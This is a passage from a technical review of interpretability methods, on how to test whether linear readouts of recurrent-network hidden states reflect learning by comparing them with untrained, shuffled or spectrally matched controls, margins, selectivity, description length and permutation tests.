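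Schwarcz and colleagues report that recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning performed almost optimally and updated their hidden states much as an ideal observer updates its beliefs. This task might be harder for a reservoir than the reward tasks, because the meaning of a signal depends on earlier signals. A fading record of the input may therefore not be enough for a linear readout.

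Two studies of transformers also indicate that training improves belief readouts. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found that the readout's error on Mess3 fell during training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) examined strings generated by two processes that influence each other. Beliefs about both processes emerged over the first few hundred training steps, and by step 50,000 a linear readout explained at least 99.2% of their variance. Transformers have no recurrent weights whose gain could be too low, so these results don't show what a tuned recurrent baseline would score.

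In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six pretrained language models long strings from 40 hidden Markov processes. At the best layer, linear readouts explained 83% to 99% of the belief variance. The readouts scored very low when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among positions or replaced them with random ones. Both controls break the link between the input and the belief. An untrained network would preserve that link, so the controls don't show how much of the variance readouts from such a network could have explained.

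In another control, Balcells and colleagues gave the models strings in which each symbol depended at most on the one before. They then tried to read from the activations the beliefs that an observer of the full process would have formed from the last few symbols. The readouts still did surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes, and the researchers acknowledge that general structure in the activations inflates the scores. They also note that Mess3 beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear readout on that process can't distinguish a network that tracks hidden states from one that represents only its next prediction.

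## What do shuffled and otherwise randomised weights control for?

Training changes the sizes of a network's weights, how long an input affects the hidden state, and which weight connects which units. An untrained network lacks all of these changes, so if a readout scores higher on the trained network, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. Other controls keep some properties of the trained weights and randomise the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such controls are easy to construct for a neural network and that each can be used to answer a different question.

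The table lists the main ways to randomise a recurrent network's weights. The researcher fits a new readout after each randomisation, and a result survives the randomisation if that readout scores as well as the one fitted to the trained network.

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | If the result survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the initialisation | Architecture and initial weight distribution | Everything training changed | The result doesn't need training |
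| Reservoir with tuned gain | Architecture, with a memory length that suits the label | Everything else training changed | Random weights with a suitable memory are enough |
| Entries shuffled within each matrix | The trained weight values | Their arrangement, and often the memory length | The result doesn't need the learned arrangement |
| Random recurrent matrix with the trained singular values | How strongly the matrix stretches vectors | The stretched directions and the eigenvalues | The amounts of stretching are enough |
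| Random recurrent matrix with the trained eigenvalues | How fast small activity grows or fades | The directions in which it does so | The growth and decay rates are enough |
| New recurrent weights only | The learned encoding of each symbol | The learned dynamics | The encoding and a random recurrence are enough |
| New input weights only | The learned recurrent weights | The learned encoding | The recurrent weights work with an arbitrary encoding |

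### Fresh draws and tuned reservoirs

Even the broadest control, freshly drawn random weights, can help separate the parts of a finding that depend on training from those that don't. In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) studied five public models that predict a missing value in a table from labelled examples. Randomly initialised copies also responded nonlinearly to the labels, so the nonlinearity was not evidence of learning. But changing one label altered the influence of the others far less in the random copies, and the researchers conclude that this interaction appears with training.

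A tuned reservoir also rules out an unsuitable memory length, as in the gain sweep by Hennig and colleagues. The best gain can differ between tasks. Suárez, Mihalik and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-based reservoir computing with the conn2res toolbox*, tested tanh reservoirs on two decision tasks. Raising the spectral radius above 1 hurt performance when the reservoir had to average two stimuli over time, but helped when a cue determined which stimuli to compare. However, *Accessing the topological properties of human brain functional sub-circuits* (2024) reports that the spectral radius did not strictly determine how well reservoirs performed, so two reservoirs with the same spectral radius may still perform differently.

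Shuffling the trained weights preserves any growth in their size. If training raises the gain of the recurrent matrix from PyTorch's default of about 0.58 to 0.9, the trace of a symbol from ten steps ago in a wide linear network rises from 0.4% of its original size to 35%. A shuffled copy keeps this longer memory, which a freshly initialised network lacks. If the shuffled copy matches the trained network while the freshly initialised one falls short, larger weights are enough to explain the difference between the trained and freshly initialised networks.

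For LSTMs and GRUs, the researcher should shuffle each gate's weights separately. Common software stores the matrices for all the gates in one block, and shuffling the whole block would mix weights that control what the network keeps with weights that supply new content.

### Renumbering the hidden units changes nothing

Moving weights around does not always produce a control. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates of a vector. If we replace $W$ by $PWP^\top$, $U$ by $PU$ and $b$ by $Pb$, nearly every weight moves to a new place. But if the new network's previous state is $Ph_{t-1}$, its next state is

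$$\tanh(PWP^\top P h_{t-1} + PUx_t + Pb) = P\tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t + b) = Ph_t,$$

because $P^\top P$ is the identity and tanh acts on each coordinate separately. The new network has the same hidden states with the units in a different order. A readout with its weights in the new order gives the same scores, and a ridge penalty doesn't change either. Any difference in separability between the two networks must come from a bug or from chance in the fitting procedure.

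Renumbering the hidden units is useful for testing other claims. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave a language model the printed weights of small networks and asked it what each had been trained to do. Renumbering changes the printed text but not the network's function, so it can show whether the model's answer depends on the order of the units. Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and the model correctly identified all ten as untrained.

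*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the hidden states among its possible controls. These rotations can test claims about what individual units represent, but they can't test linear separability, because a linear readout rotated in the same way gets the same score.

If we renumber the units in the recurrent matrix $W$ but leave the input matrix $U$ alone, the network computes a different function. $W$ keeps its eigenvalues and singular values, but each input weight now feeds a different part of the circuit. This shuffle controls for the match between the input and recurrent weights.

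### A shuffle that removes a memory

Consider a tanh network with 100 hidden units. Its initial recurrent weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.09, so its spectral radius is about $0.09 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.9$. Suppose training adds $0.015\,s_i s_j$ to the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, where half of the numbers $s_i$ are 1 and half are −1. This change is a rank-one matrix, since every column is a multiple of the vector $s$. Multiplying it by $s$ gives

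$$0.015\,s\,(s^\top s) = 0.015 \times 100\,s = 1.5\,s,$$

so it has an eigenvalue of 1.5, and the trained matrix has one close to that. The added numbers are only a sixth of the standard deviation of the initial weights, and a histogram of the weights would barely show them.

The new eigenvalue gives the network a long-lasting memory. Without input or biases, activity along $s$ grows until the tanh units begin to level off, and the network settles into one of two stable states, in which most units have either the signs in $s$ or the opposite signs. An early symbol that pushes the network towards one of these states can affect it until later symbols push it out.

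The 10,000 recurrent weights have a variance of $0.09^2 + 0.015^2 = 0.008325$ and so a standard deviation of about 0.091. Shuffling them gives a matrix with a spectral radius of about 0.91. Every value is still there, but the small additions no longer reinforce one another. In a linear approximation, the effect of a symbol shrinks to about 1% of its original size after 50 steps. If the label depends on early symbols, the shuffled copy will probably do worse because their effect has faded. A lower score would not show that the label requires the arrangement that training found, since another arrangement with an equally long memory might do as well.

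A better control would replace the signs in $s$ with new random ones. The network would keep an eigenvalue of about 1.5 but lose any match between $s$ and the input weights. If a symbol's input weights have the same signs as $s$, they push the network along $s$ roughly ten times as hard as weights of the same size with random signs.

The effect of shuffling can also depend on the signs given to the hidden units. Because tanh is an odd function, we can reverse the sign of a hidden unit without changing the network's output, as long as we also reverse the signs of its bias and its connections to other units, the input and the output. If we do this for every unit with $s_i = -1$, each product $s_i s_j$ becomes 1, so training's contribution is 0.015 in every entry of the recurrent weight matrix. Shuffling this matrix keeps the average weight at 0.015 and preserves the eigenvalue of about 1.5.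 Shuffling therefore removes everything training added to the recurrent weights of the original network but none of what it added to the sign-reversed version, even though the two trained networks gave the same outputs. Researchers should therefore measure how long a shuffled copy retains information about an input before they interpret its score.

### Matching the spectrum

Rescaling the shuffled matrix to a spectral radius of 1.5 doesn't restore the original dynamics. The trained matrix has one eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, while the rescaled matrix has about 56, spread over a disk. A random tanh network with this gain tends to be chaotic, so it is unlikely to hold one early symbol in a stable state.

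Keeping the singular values doesn't preserve the memory either. This control factors the weight matrix as $A\Sigma B^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, then replaces $A$ and $B$ with random orthogonal matrices. If the matrix is large, the resulting spectral radius is about the root mean square of the singular values. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared weights, which shuffling also preserves, so the spectral radius is again about 0.91.

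Replacing $W$ with $QWQ^\top$, where $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix, preserves both its eigenvalues and its singular values. In a linear network, this has the same effect on separability as multiplying the input weights by $Q^\top$, since a new readout can undo the remaining rotation. In a tanh network, it also changes which units saturate together. If separability drops under this control, the cause can't be a change in the eigenvalues, but it could be the lost alignment between the recurrent and input weights or the different saturation.

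Redrawing only the input weights or only the recurrent weights can help locate what training contributed. Wieting and Kiela made a similar split between word vectors and LSTM weights. But the two effects need not be additive. In the rank-one example, new recurrent weights would remove the long-lasting memory, while new input weights would keep that memory but make it hard for the input to reach. The score could collapse in both cases, so adding the two drops would count the same learned mechanism twice.

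### Training changes a few directions

A trained network may also keep much of its initial random structure. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, wrote the final recurrent matrix as

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W,$$

where $W_0$ contains the initial weights and $\Delta W$ the changes. They trained tanh networks of 256 units on three tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of two channels. In another, it had to judge whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. The third required it to compare two pulses separated by a delay.

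Training could alter every weight, but the change $\Delta W$ was small compared with the initial matrix $W_0$. The Frobenius norm of $W_0$ is about $g\sqrt{N}$, where $g$ is the gain and $N$ is the number of units, which gives 14.4 for 256 units at a gain of 0.9. The norm of $\Delta W$ did not grow with network size, and it fell as the gain rose. Schuessler and colleagues then replaced $\Delta W$ with its best approximation of each rank. A rank between 2 and 10, depending on the task and the gain, was enough to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value.

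The pattern also appeared in a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Rank-10 changes added to the intact initial weights were enough to reach the final accuracy, whereas approximating the complete weight matrices required more than half of the full rank.

*Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (Pellegrino, 2023) found that the weights also stay within one low-dimensional subspace throughout learning, both in a network trained on a movement task and in networks fitted to neural recordings from that task. The trained network's hidden states may therefore get much of their geometry from the initial weights, which would help explain why untrained networks often come close to trained ones. However, the evidence comes mostly from tasks with few inputs and outputs, and tracking a large automaton might require higher-rank weight changes.

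Small weight changes can still have large effects. In the rank-one example, the square root of the sum of squared entries is 9 for the initial matrix and only 1.5 for the change, which still creates a lasting memory. Schuessler and colleagues also note that even vanishingly small weight changes can produce large eigenvalues that alter the dynamics.

They also shuffled $W_0$ while keeping $\Delta W$. This strongly degraded performance on all three tasks unless the initial weights were very weak, so the learned changes depended on the particular random matrix in which they arose. A linear network shows why. With a constant input, it settles to the output

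$$z = w^\top (I - W)^{-1} m,$$

where $m$ and $w$ are the input and output vectors. The first change that gradient descent makes is proportional to $B^\top w\,m^\top B^\top$, with $B = (I - W_0)^{-1}$. Training thus adapts the change to the ways in which the initial weights already pass signals on, and these amplify its effect. To first order, shuffling $W_0$ after training leaves only $(1-g^2)^2$ of the intended output, which is 41% at a gain of 0.6 and 4% at 0.9. Simulations of the linear network agreed in direction but differed noticeably in size, especially when the target output was large.

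These losses are weaker evidence about linear separability than they seem, because Schuessler and colleagues scored the shuffled networks with the output weights from training and didn't fit a new readout. If the only effect of shuffling is to shrink the output to 41% of its target, a new readout with weights about 2.4 times as large would correct this. The hidden states may therefore keep information that the original output layer can no longer use.

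If the initial weights are still available, they are worth including among the untrained controls. Comparing the trained network with them isolates the effect of the weight change from training, $\Delta W$, while using newly drawn weights also changes the random matrix to which $\Delta W$ was adapted.

### Several matched controls in image networks

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, compared several matched controls in feedforward image networks. For each layer, they measured how much of the variance in small patches of its input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output on held-out images. They then replaced that layer's weights with random ones, leaving its input unchanged. Further controls gave the random weights one property of the trained layer.

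Of the 13 networks tested, nine were trained on ImageNet and four on the smaller CIFAR datasets. Random weights preserved more of the input than trained ones in 10 of the 13. The table gives the average differences from random weights for three networks.

| Network | Fully trained layer | Trained singular vectors | Trained singular values | Trained activation sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
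| ResNet50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.018 | −0.031 |

The sparsity control shifts each channel's bias until the channel is active as often as in the trained layer. Matching sparsity or singular values lowered recoverability in all 13 networks, while matching singular vectors raised it in 11. These effects nearly cancel in ResNet50, so a researcher with only the usual untrained baseline would find almost no difference and might conclude that training had changed nothing relevant.

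No single control explained the results across networks. Spiridonov and colleagues counted a control as an explanation if it removed at least half of the squared difference between trained and random weights, summed over layers. Sparsity did this in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the scale and shift of the normalisation layers did it in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, and the singular vectors did it in MobileNetV2. No control met this threshold in the other four ImageNet networks. The researchers tried up to eight candidate controls per network, so they treat a success as consistent with a mechanism, not as proof of one.

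Matching more properties didn't always bring the random network closer to the trained one. In VGG16, matching the singular values reduced the squared difference between them by 36%, but matching both the singular values and the sparsity made it about two and a half times as large as with plain random weights.

These experiments measured how much of the input a layer preserves, but a layer can discard much of its input while making a label easier to separate. They also changed one layer at a time, whereas a recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so a small mismatch in a control can compound over a sequence. No study seems to have applied a comparable set of controls to the hidden states of a trained recurrent network. The closest recurrent examples are reservoirs wired like brains.

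### Rewired and shuffled brain wiring

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. Researchers use connectomes as the fixed recurrent weights of a reservoir and compare them with randomised versions. These controls work in the same way as those for trained networks, although the wiring comes from evolution and development rather than gradient descent. Because most possible connections in a brain are absent, researchers can either rewire the connections or keep them in place and shuffle their weights. In a fully connected network, they can only shuffle the weights.

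Suárez and colleagues measured the memory capacity of reservoirs, meaning how well a linear readout can recover earlier inputs. They compared each connectome with 500 rewired versions that had the same number of connections at each node, and varied the networks' spectral radius. The human connectome came from brain scans of 66 people. The table gives the result at a spectral radius of 1 for humans and at peak memory capacity for the other species.

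| Connectome | Spectral radius | p-value against rewired versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.002 |
| Macaque | 1.15 | below 0.002 |
| Rat | 1.15 | below 0.002 |
| Mouse | 1.05 | below 0.002 |
| Fruit fly | 0.9 | 0.11 |

All four mammalian connectomes had more memory capacity than their rewired versions. The original and rewired networks had the same spectral radius and the same number of connections at each node, so neither property can explain the difference. But the rewired versions lack other features of a brain, such as its division into modules.

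Results also depend on which random networks serve as the baseline. In *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs*, random networks with modules nested inside larger modules had a higher memory capacity than the measured connectome whenever the spectral radius was below 1. The advantage of real wiring can also disappear when both kinds of network are optimised. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* compared reservoirs based on the human connectome with randomly connected ones in six prediction tasks. After 3,000 generations of simulated evolution each, the best reservoirs of the two kinds performed about equally well.

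*The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction* (Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the connections from that of the weights. The study modelled networks of up to 1,500 neurons from the fruit fly's brain and used them to predict chaotic orbits near two larger bodies. It compared the real network with a fully random one and with two hybrids, one with real connections and random weights, the other with real weights and random connections. All the networks had the same proportion of possible connections and a spectral radius of 0.99.

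With a weak ridge penalty, the fully random reservoirs overfitted as they grew, while those with real connections and weights did much better on test data. The hybrids fell in between, and in large reservoirs the real weights helped more than the real connections. With the strongest penalty in the study, however, the reservoir with real connections and weights had the highest error in nearly all conditions. A control's result therefore depends on how the researcher fits the readout as well as on the weights.

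Costi and colleagues then kept the fly's connections and shuffled its weights among them. At every reservoir size and penalty, the errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of real weights on random connections. They conclude that the position of each weight within the wiring is essential to the benefit. Unlike in the rank-one example, a lower spectral radius can't explain the shuffle's effect, because they rescaled every matrix to a spectral radius of 0.99. But the other eigenvalues could still differ, and they didn't compare how long the reservoirs retained information about their inputs.

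## How can learning be shown when both networks are separable?

If a readout scores 100% on both a trained network and its untrained copy, the difference in accuracy is zero regardless of what training changed. This ceiling problem is most likely with small automata, short strings and labels that depend on the last few symbols, because random networks handle all of these well.

Training can change the hidden states even when the trained and untrained networks both have zero readout error. Suppose a readout with weights $v$ separates the states $h$, and $A$ is any invertible matrix. The weights $(A^{-1})^\top v$ then separate the states $Ah$, because both readouts compute the same scores. Training could therefore move two classes a thousand times further apart without changing the result of a separability test. Detecting such changes requires a measure that still varies when the error is zero.

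### Margin and spread

One such measure is the margin. If the labels $y_i$ are 1 and −1, the largest margin that any hyperplane achieves is

$$\kappa = \max_{\|v\|=1,\;c}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(v \cdot h_i + c).$$

Multiplying every hidden state by ten also multiplies $\kappa$ by ten, so we should divide $\kappa$ by the spread $R$, the root mean square distance of the states from their average.

The ratio $\kappa/R$ can show that a separation is too narrow to be of practical use. In a contractive network, two long strings that differ only in their first symbol have opposite parity but nearly the same state, so any hyperplane that separates them must pass close to both. For the 16-unit networks of Tiňo and colleagues, the contraction bound limits the parity margin on strings of 20 symbols to about 0.00006, in a state space with a diameter of 4. A network that has learned parity can keep the states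 of such strings far apart.

The margin depends on the worst state, so adding strings to the sample can lower it but never raise it, and both networks must read the same strings for their margins to be comparable. The margin also tends to grow during training for the labels the network predicts, because larger output scores reduce the training error. A larger margin is more informative for labels the output layer never had to produce, such as automaton states with the same output. Even then, an untrained network with a better gain might match it.

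A measure that depends less on single states compares the distance between the class averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ with the spread within the classes:

$$J(v) = \frac{\big(v \cdot (m_1 - m_2)\big)^2}{v^\top S\, v},$$

where $S$ is the average covariance matrix of the two classes. Its largest value over all $v$ is the same for the states $h$ and $Ah$, so unlike the margin it ignores any stretching that affects the gap between classes and the spread within them equally. Which is preferable depends on whether small differences matter to the claim. Adding noise to the hidden states before fitting the readout, as Hennig and colleagues did, is a practical way to make them matter.

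### Fewer examples and longer strings

Readouts from two networks may need very different numbers of labelled examples to reach, say, 95% held-out accuracy, even if both eventually reach 100%. A researcher can compare the networks by fitting readouts to the same $n$ labelled sequences for several values of $n$ and plotting held-out accuracy against $n$. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM fell far behind the trained ones only when the readout had little data.

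Too little data can also hide a difference, because the readout may fail on both networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained readouts on 400, 4,000 and about 40,000 sentences. The smaller samples worked well for predicting parts of speech, but they greatly reduced accuracy when the readout had to find the word that each word depends on in a parse tree. Comparing the two networks' accuracy at several sample sizes is therefore more informative than comparing it at one.

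Testing on longer strings is another way to bring scores below the ceiling. For example, a researcher can fit the readout to strings of up to 10 symbols and score it on strings of 20, 50 and 100. Keeping the readout fixed tests whether the network keeps the classes in the same regions as strings grow. Fitting a new readout at each length tests only whether the classes are still separable. A network whose states drift might pass the second test and fail the first.

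On parity, a contractive reservoir must eventually fail both tests as strings get longer, while van Rossem and Saxe's trained network still classified very long strings correctly. If recent symbols determine the label, the reservoir can handle long strings too, but the two networks may still differ on Hennig and colleagues' measure of memory, the time a state takes to return to rest.

### Random labels and selectivity

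Random labels test how much a readout can fit without any meaning, and the result depends on how the researcher assigns them. If every hidden state gets its own random label, held-out accuracy is at chance for any network, so only the fit to the training states is informative. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each distinct word one random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. A readout can generalise on this control task, but only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

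$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

From the first trained layer of ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model, a linear readout predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a readout with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did so with 97.3%. On the control labels, the linear readout scored 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%, so their selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 and 4.5 points. The nonlinear readout could evidently have reached much of its score by memorising words.

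The same measure distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one when accuracy barely does. The untrained network is a random bidirectional LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and all the readouts are linear.

| Hidden states | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

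A readout on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained network, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang argue that a readout on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so it must use something that emerged in training. Nearly all of the selectivity gap comes from lower accuracy on the control labels, so it shows mainly that words are harder to identify from the trained layer. Their argument works because accuracy on the real labels didn't fall too. If it had, the higher selectivity could have meant only that the layer had lost information.

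High selectivity doesn't show learning without an untrained baseline for comparison, because even the untrained LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which may be true even if the network didn't learn that encoding in training.

Selectivity can also mislead about how much a readout can learn by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the usual classifier with a prompt to the language model. This method reached 74.48% on control labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. It had the worst selectivity of the methods tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random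 labels. If a network keeps word identity in an accessible form, high control accuracy is partly due to the network.

For recurrent networks, control labels should be based on whatever shortcut an untrained network offers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example for transformers. Its readouts predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning steps recovers the correct answer when patched in. States from early in the chain do so more often. One control assigns each position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position can't help tell those states apart. All 50 readouts in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in area under the curve for one model and 0.26 for the other.

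The equivalent for formal languages would be to shuffle automaton states among strings that share their last five symbols. Any advantage over that control must come from earlier symbols. An untrained network with a long memory could also have this advantage, so the comparison still needs an untrained network.

### Description length

Accuracy does not measure how difficult it is to extract the labels from the hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Fewer bits are needed when the states predict the labels well, but the total also includes the bits needed to describe the readout.

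Their online code pays for the readout indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at full cost, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then fit the same readout to that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, refit on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{hidden states}),$$

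where $p_i$ is the readout fitted to the first $i$ blocks and $S$ is the number of blocks. A label that the readout predicts with probability 0.99 costs 0.01 bits, and one with probability 0.5 costs a full bit.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels from two classes, and readouts on both networks are perfect once they have seen all of them. The trained network's readout learns sooner:

| Labels sent | Trained: probability of correct label | Trained: bits | Untrained: probability of correct label | Untrained: bits |
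|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.60 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.75 | 83 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 119 | | 301 |

The online code thus turns the curve of accuracy against examples into a single number. The variational code pays for the readout directly. It treats the readout's weights $\theta$ as uncertain and adds the cost of describing them to the cost of the labels:

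$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights fixed in advance, $\beta$ is the fitted distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$. Weights that need little precision add few bits. In the version that Voita and Titov used, fitting also removes unneeded units from a nonlinear readout. On ELMo's first layer, fitting reduced the readout's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real parts of speech, but to 272 and 260 for control labels.

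Description length can correctly show that real labels are easier to read out than control labels when accuracy suggests the opposite. On ELMo's word vectors, a nonlinear readout scored higher on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but encoding the control labels took 302 kilobits and encoding the real ones took 173. Across ten readout designs, accuracy put the two in the wrong order eight times, and description length never did.

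Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random orthonormal matrices in the layers above them. The table gives results for the first of those layers, using nonlinear readouts.

| Label | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Kilobits, word vectors only | Kilobits, random | Kilobits, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
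| Type of phrase | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic role | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Same referent? | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, the random network's accuracy is 2.1 points lower than the trained network's, and its code is about 50% longer. The difference in code length looks larger partly because of the units, since the random network also makes nearly twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%). Relative to the word vectors alone, the random layer provides 68% of the trained layer's gain in accuracy and 62% of its saving in bits, so the two measures nearly agree. For semantic roles the figures are 31% and 9%, so description length shows a larger difference between the networks than accuracy does. For shared reference, random context raised accuracy slightly but made the code longer.

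They conclude that context helps the random network at most half as much as the trained one. This holds for compression ratios under the online code, but not for bits saved on parts of speech and grammatical relations. Description length also depends on the kind of readout, the block sizes and, with a weight penalty, the scale of the hidden states. If a label is easy to read from recent symbols, an untrained network's states will also give it a short code.

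### Compressing and expanding the hidden states

The measures so far all require a label. The dimension of the hidden states can also change with training while the classes remain separable. A common measure is the participation ratio,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the states' covariance matrix. It equals 50 if the states vary equally in 50 directions and 1 if they vary along a single line.

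In *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks by balancing compression and expansion* (2022), Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues studied how training changes the dimension of the hidden states. Their simulations and mathematical analysis show that gradient descent can compress the hidden states to suit the task, while the network still generalises to new inputs. If the classes aren't separable in the input, the network may need to expand the dimension in early time steps and compress it later. Networks that were strongly chaotic before training were especially good at learning this balance.

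A random nonlinear network already provides expansion, which helps a readout fit arbitrary labels. Compression discards differences within a class, so it makes arbitrary labels harder to fit but leaves the real ones separable. After training, a network could therefore score the same on the real labels as it did with its initial weights, but lower on random ones. This is consistent with van Rossem and Saxe's observation that hidden states merge.

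A network also loses dimensions when it forgets, so a lower dimension alone is not evidence of learning. In a wide linear reservoir with gain $g$ that reads independent symbols, the eigenvalues shrink by a factor of $g^2$ per step into the past, so the participation ratio is $(1+g^2)/(1-g^2)$, which is 9.5 at a gain of 0.9 and 1.7 at a gain of 0.5. A researcher who finds compression has to check that labels that depend on early symbols are still readable. *Compression Through Time* (2026) notes that few studies have followed information over time in recurrent networks, so it isn't clear how general these patterns are.

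### Testing against many random networks

Whatever the measure, a researcher has to decide whether the trained network's value is unusual for a random one. The p-value described earlier, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, works for any score and for any suitable weight control, not just fresh draws. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of random network $b$, it is

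$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } b \text{ with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network were just another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so its chance of ranking first would be $1/(B+1)$. The added 1 counts the trained network itself and keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$.

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which occurs when the trained network beats all of them. With 20, the smallest is 0.048. Testing many layers or labels requires more random networks. A researcher who tests 13 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 13 needs at least 259.

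The test doesn't solve the ceiling problem. If all the networks score 100%, every random score ties with the trained one and the p-value is 1. The same networks may give a p-value of 0.01 when $T$ is the margin or the negative of the description length.

Besides its two experiments on BERT, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests whether a linear readout can recover the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model, again using 100 random copies for comparison. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random average. That number is so large partly because the random copies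 varied little, so it is stronger evidence that the gap exists than that the gap is large.

The test treats the trained network as fixed, so it supports a conclusion about only that network. To draw a conclusion about the training procedure, a researcher would have to train several networks and could compare each with its own initial weights. If training were equally likely to raise or lower a network's score, the probability that all five of five networks improved would be 1/32, or about 0.03.

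### A molecule generator and brain recordings

The gap between trained and untrained networks varies widely, as two recent studies of networks without recurrence show. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) examined SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. They trained it to favour molecules that score high for drug-likeness, then fitted linear readouts to predict 11 chemical properties from its internal vectors for 32,054 molecules.

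The readouts did well and fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so that control alone would have suggested a real finding. But readouts from an untrained copy of the network scored within 0.036 of those from the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness, which training rewarded, the readouts explained 58.6% of the variance with the trained network and 58.1% with the untrained one. All these properties can be computed from the molecule's structure, which both networks receive as input.

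A S and colleagues used only one random copy, so the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.5, but more copies are unlikely to make a gap of 0.005 important. They point out that training clearly had an effect, because only the trained network generates good molecules. The readouts tested properties that training did not need to make more accessible.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) compares pretrained and random versions of networks that process EEG, electrical recordings of brain activity. The table gives the area under the curve in percent, where guessing scores 50.

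| Network and task | Pretrained | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVE: seizure or not (CHB-MIT) | 79.3 | 69.1 | +10.2 |
| REVE: Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 76.7 | 57.4 | +19.3 |
| BIOT: Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 68.7 | 63.3 | +5.4 |
| BIOT: Alzheimer's or healthy | 83.6 | 83.5 | +0.1 |
| REVE: normal, mild impairment or dementia (CAUEEG) | 57.0 | 66.7 | −9.7 |

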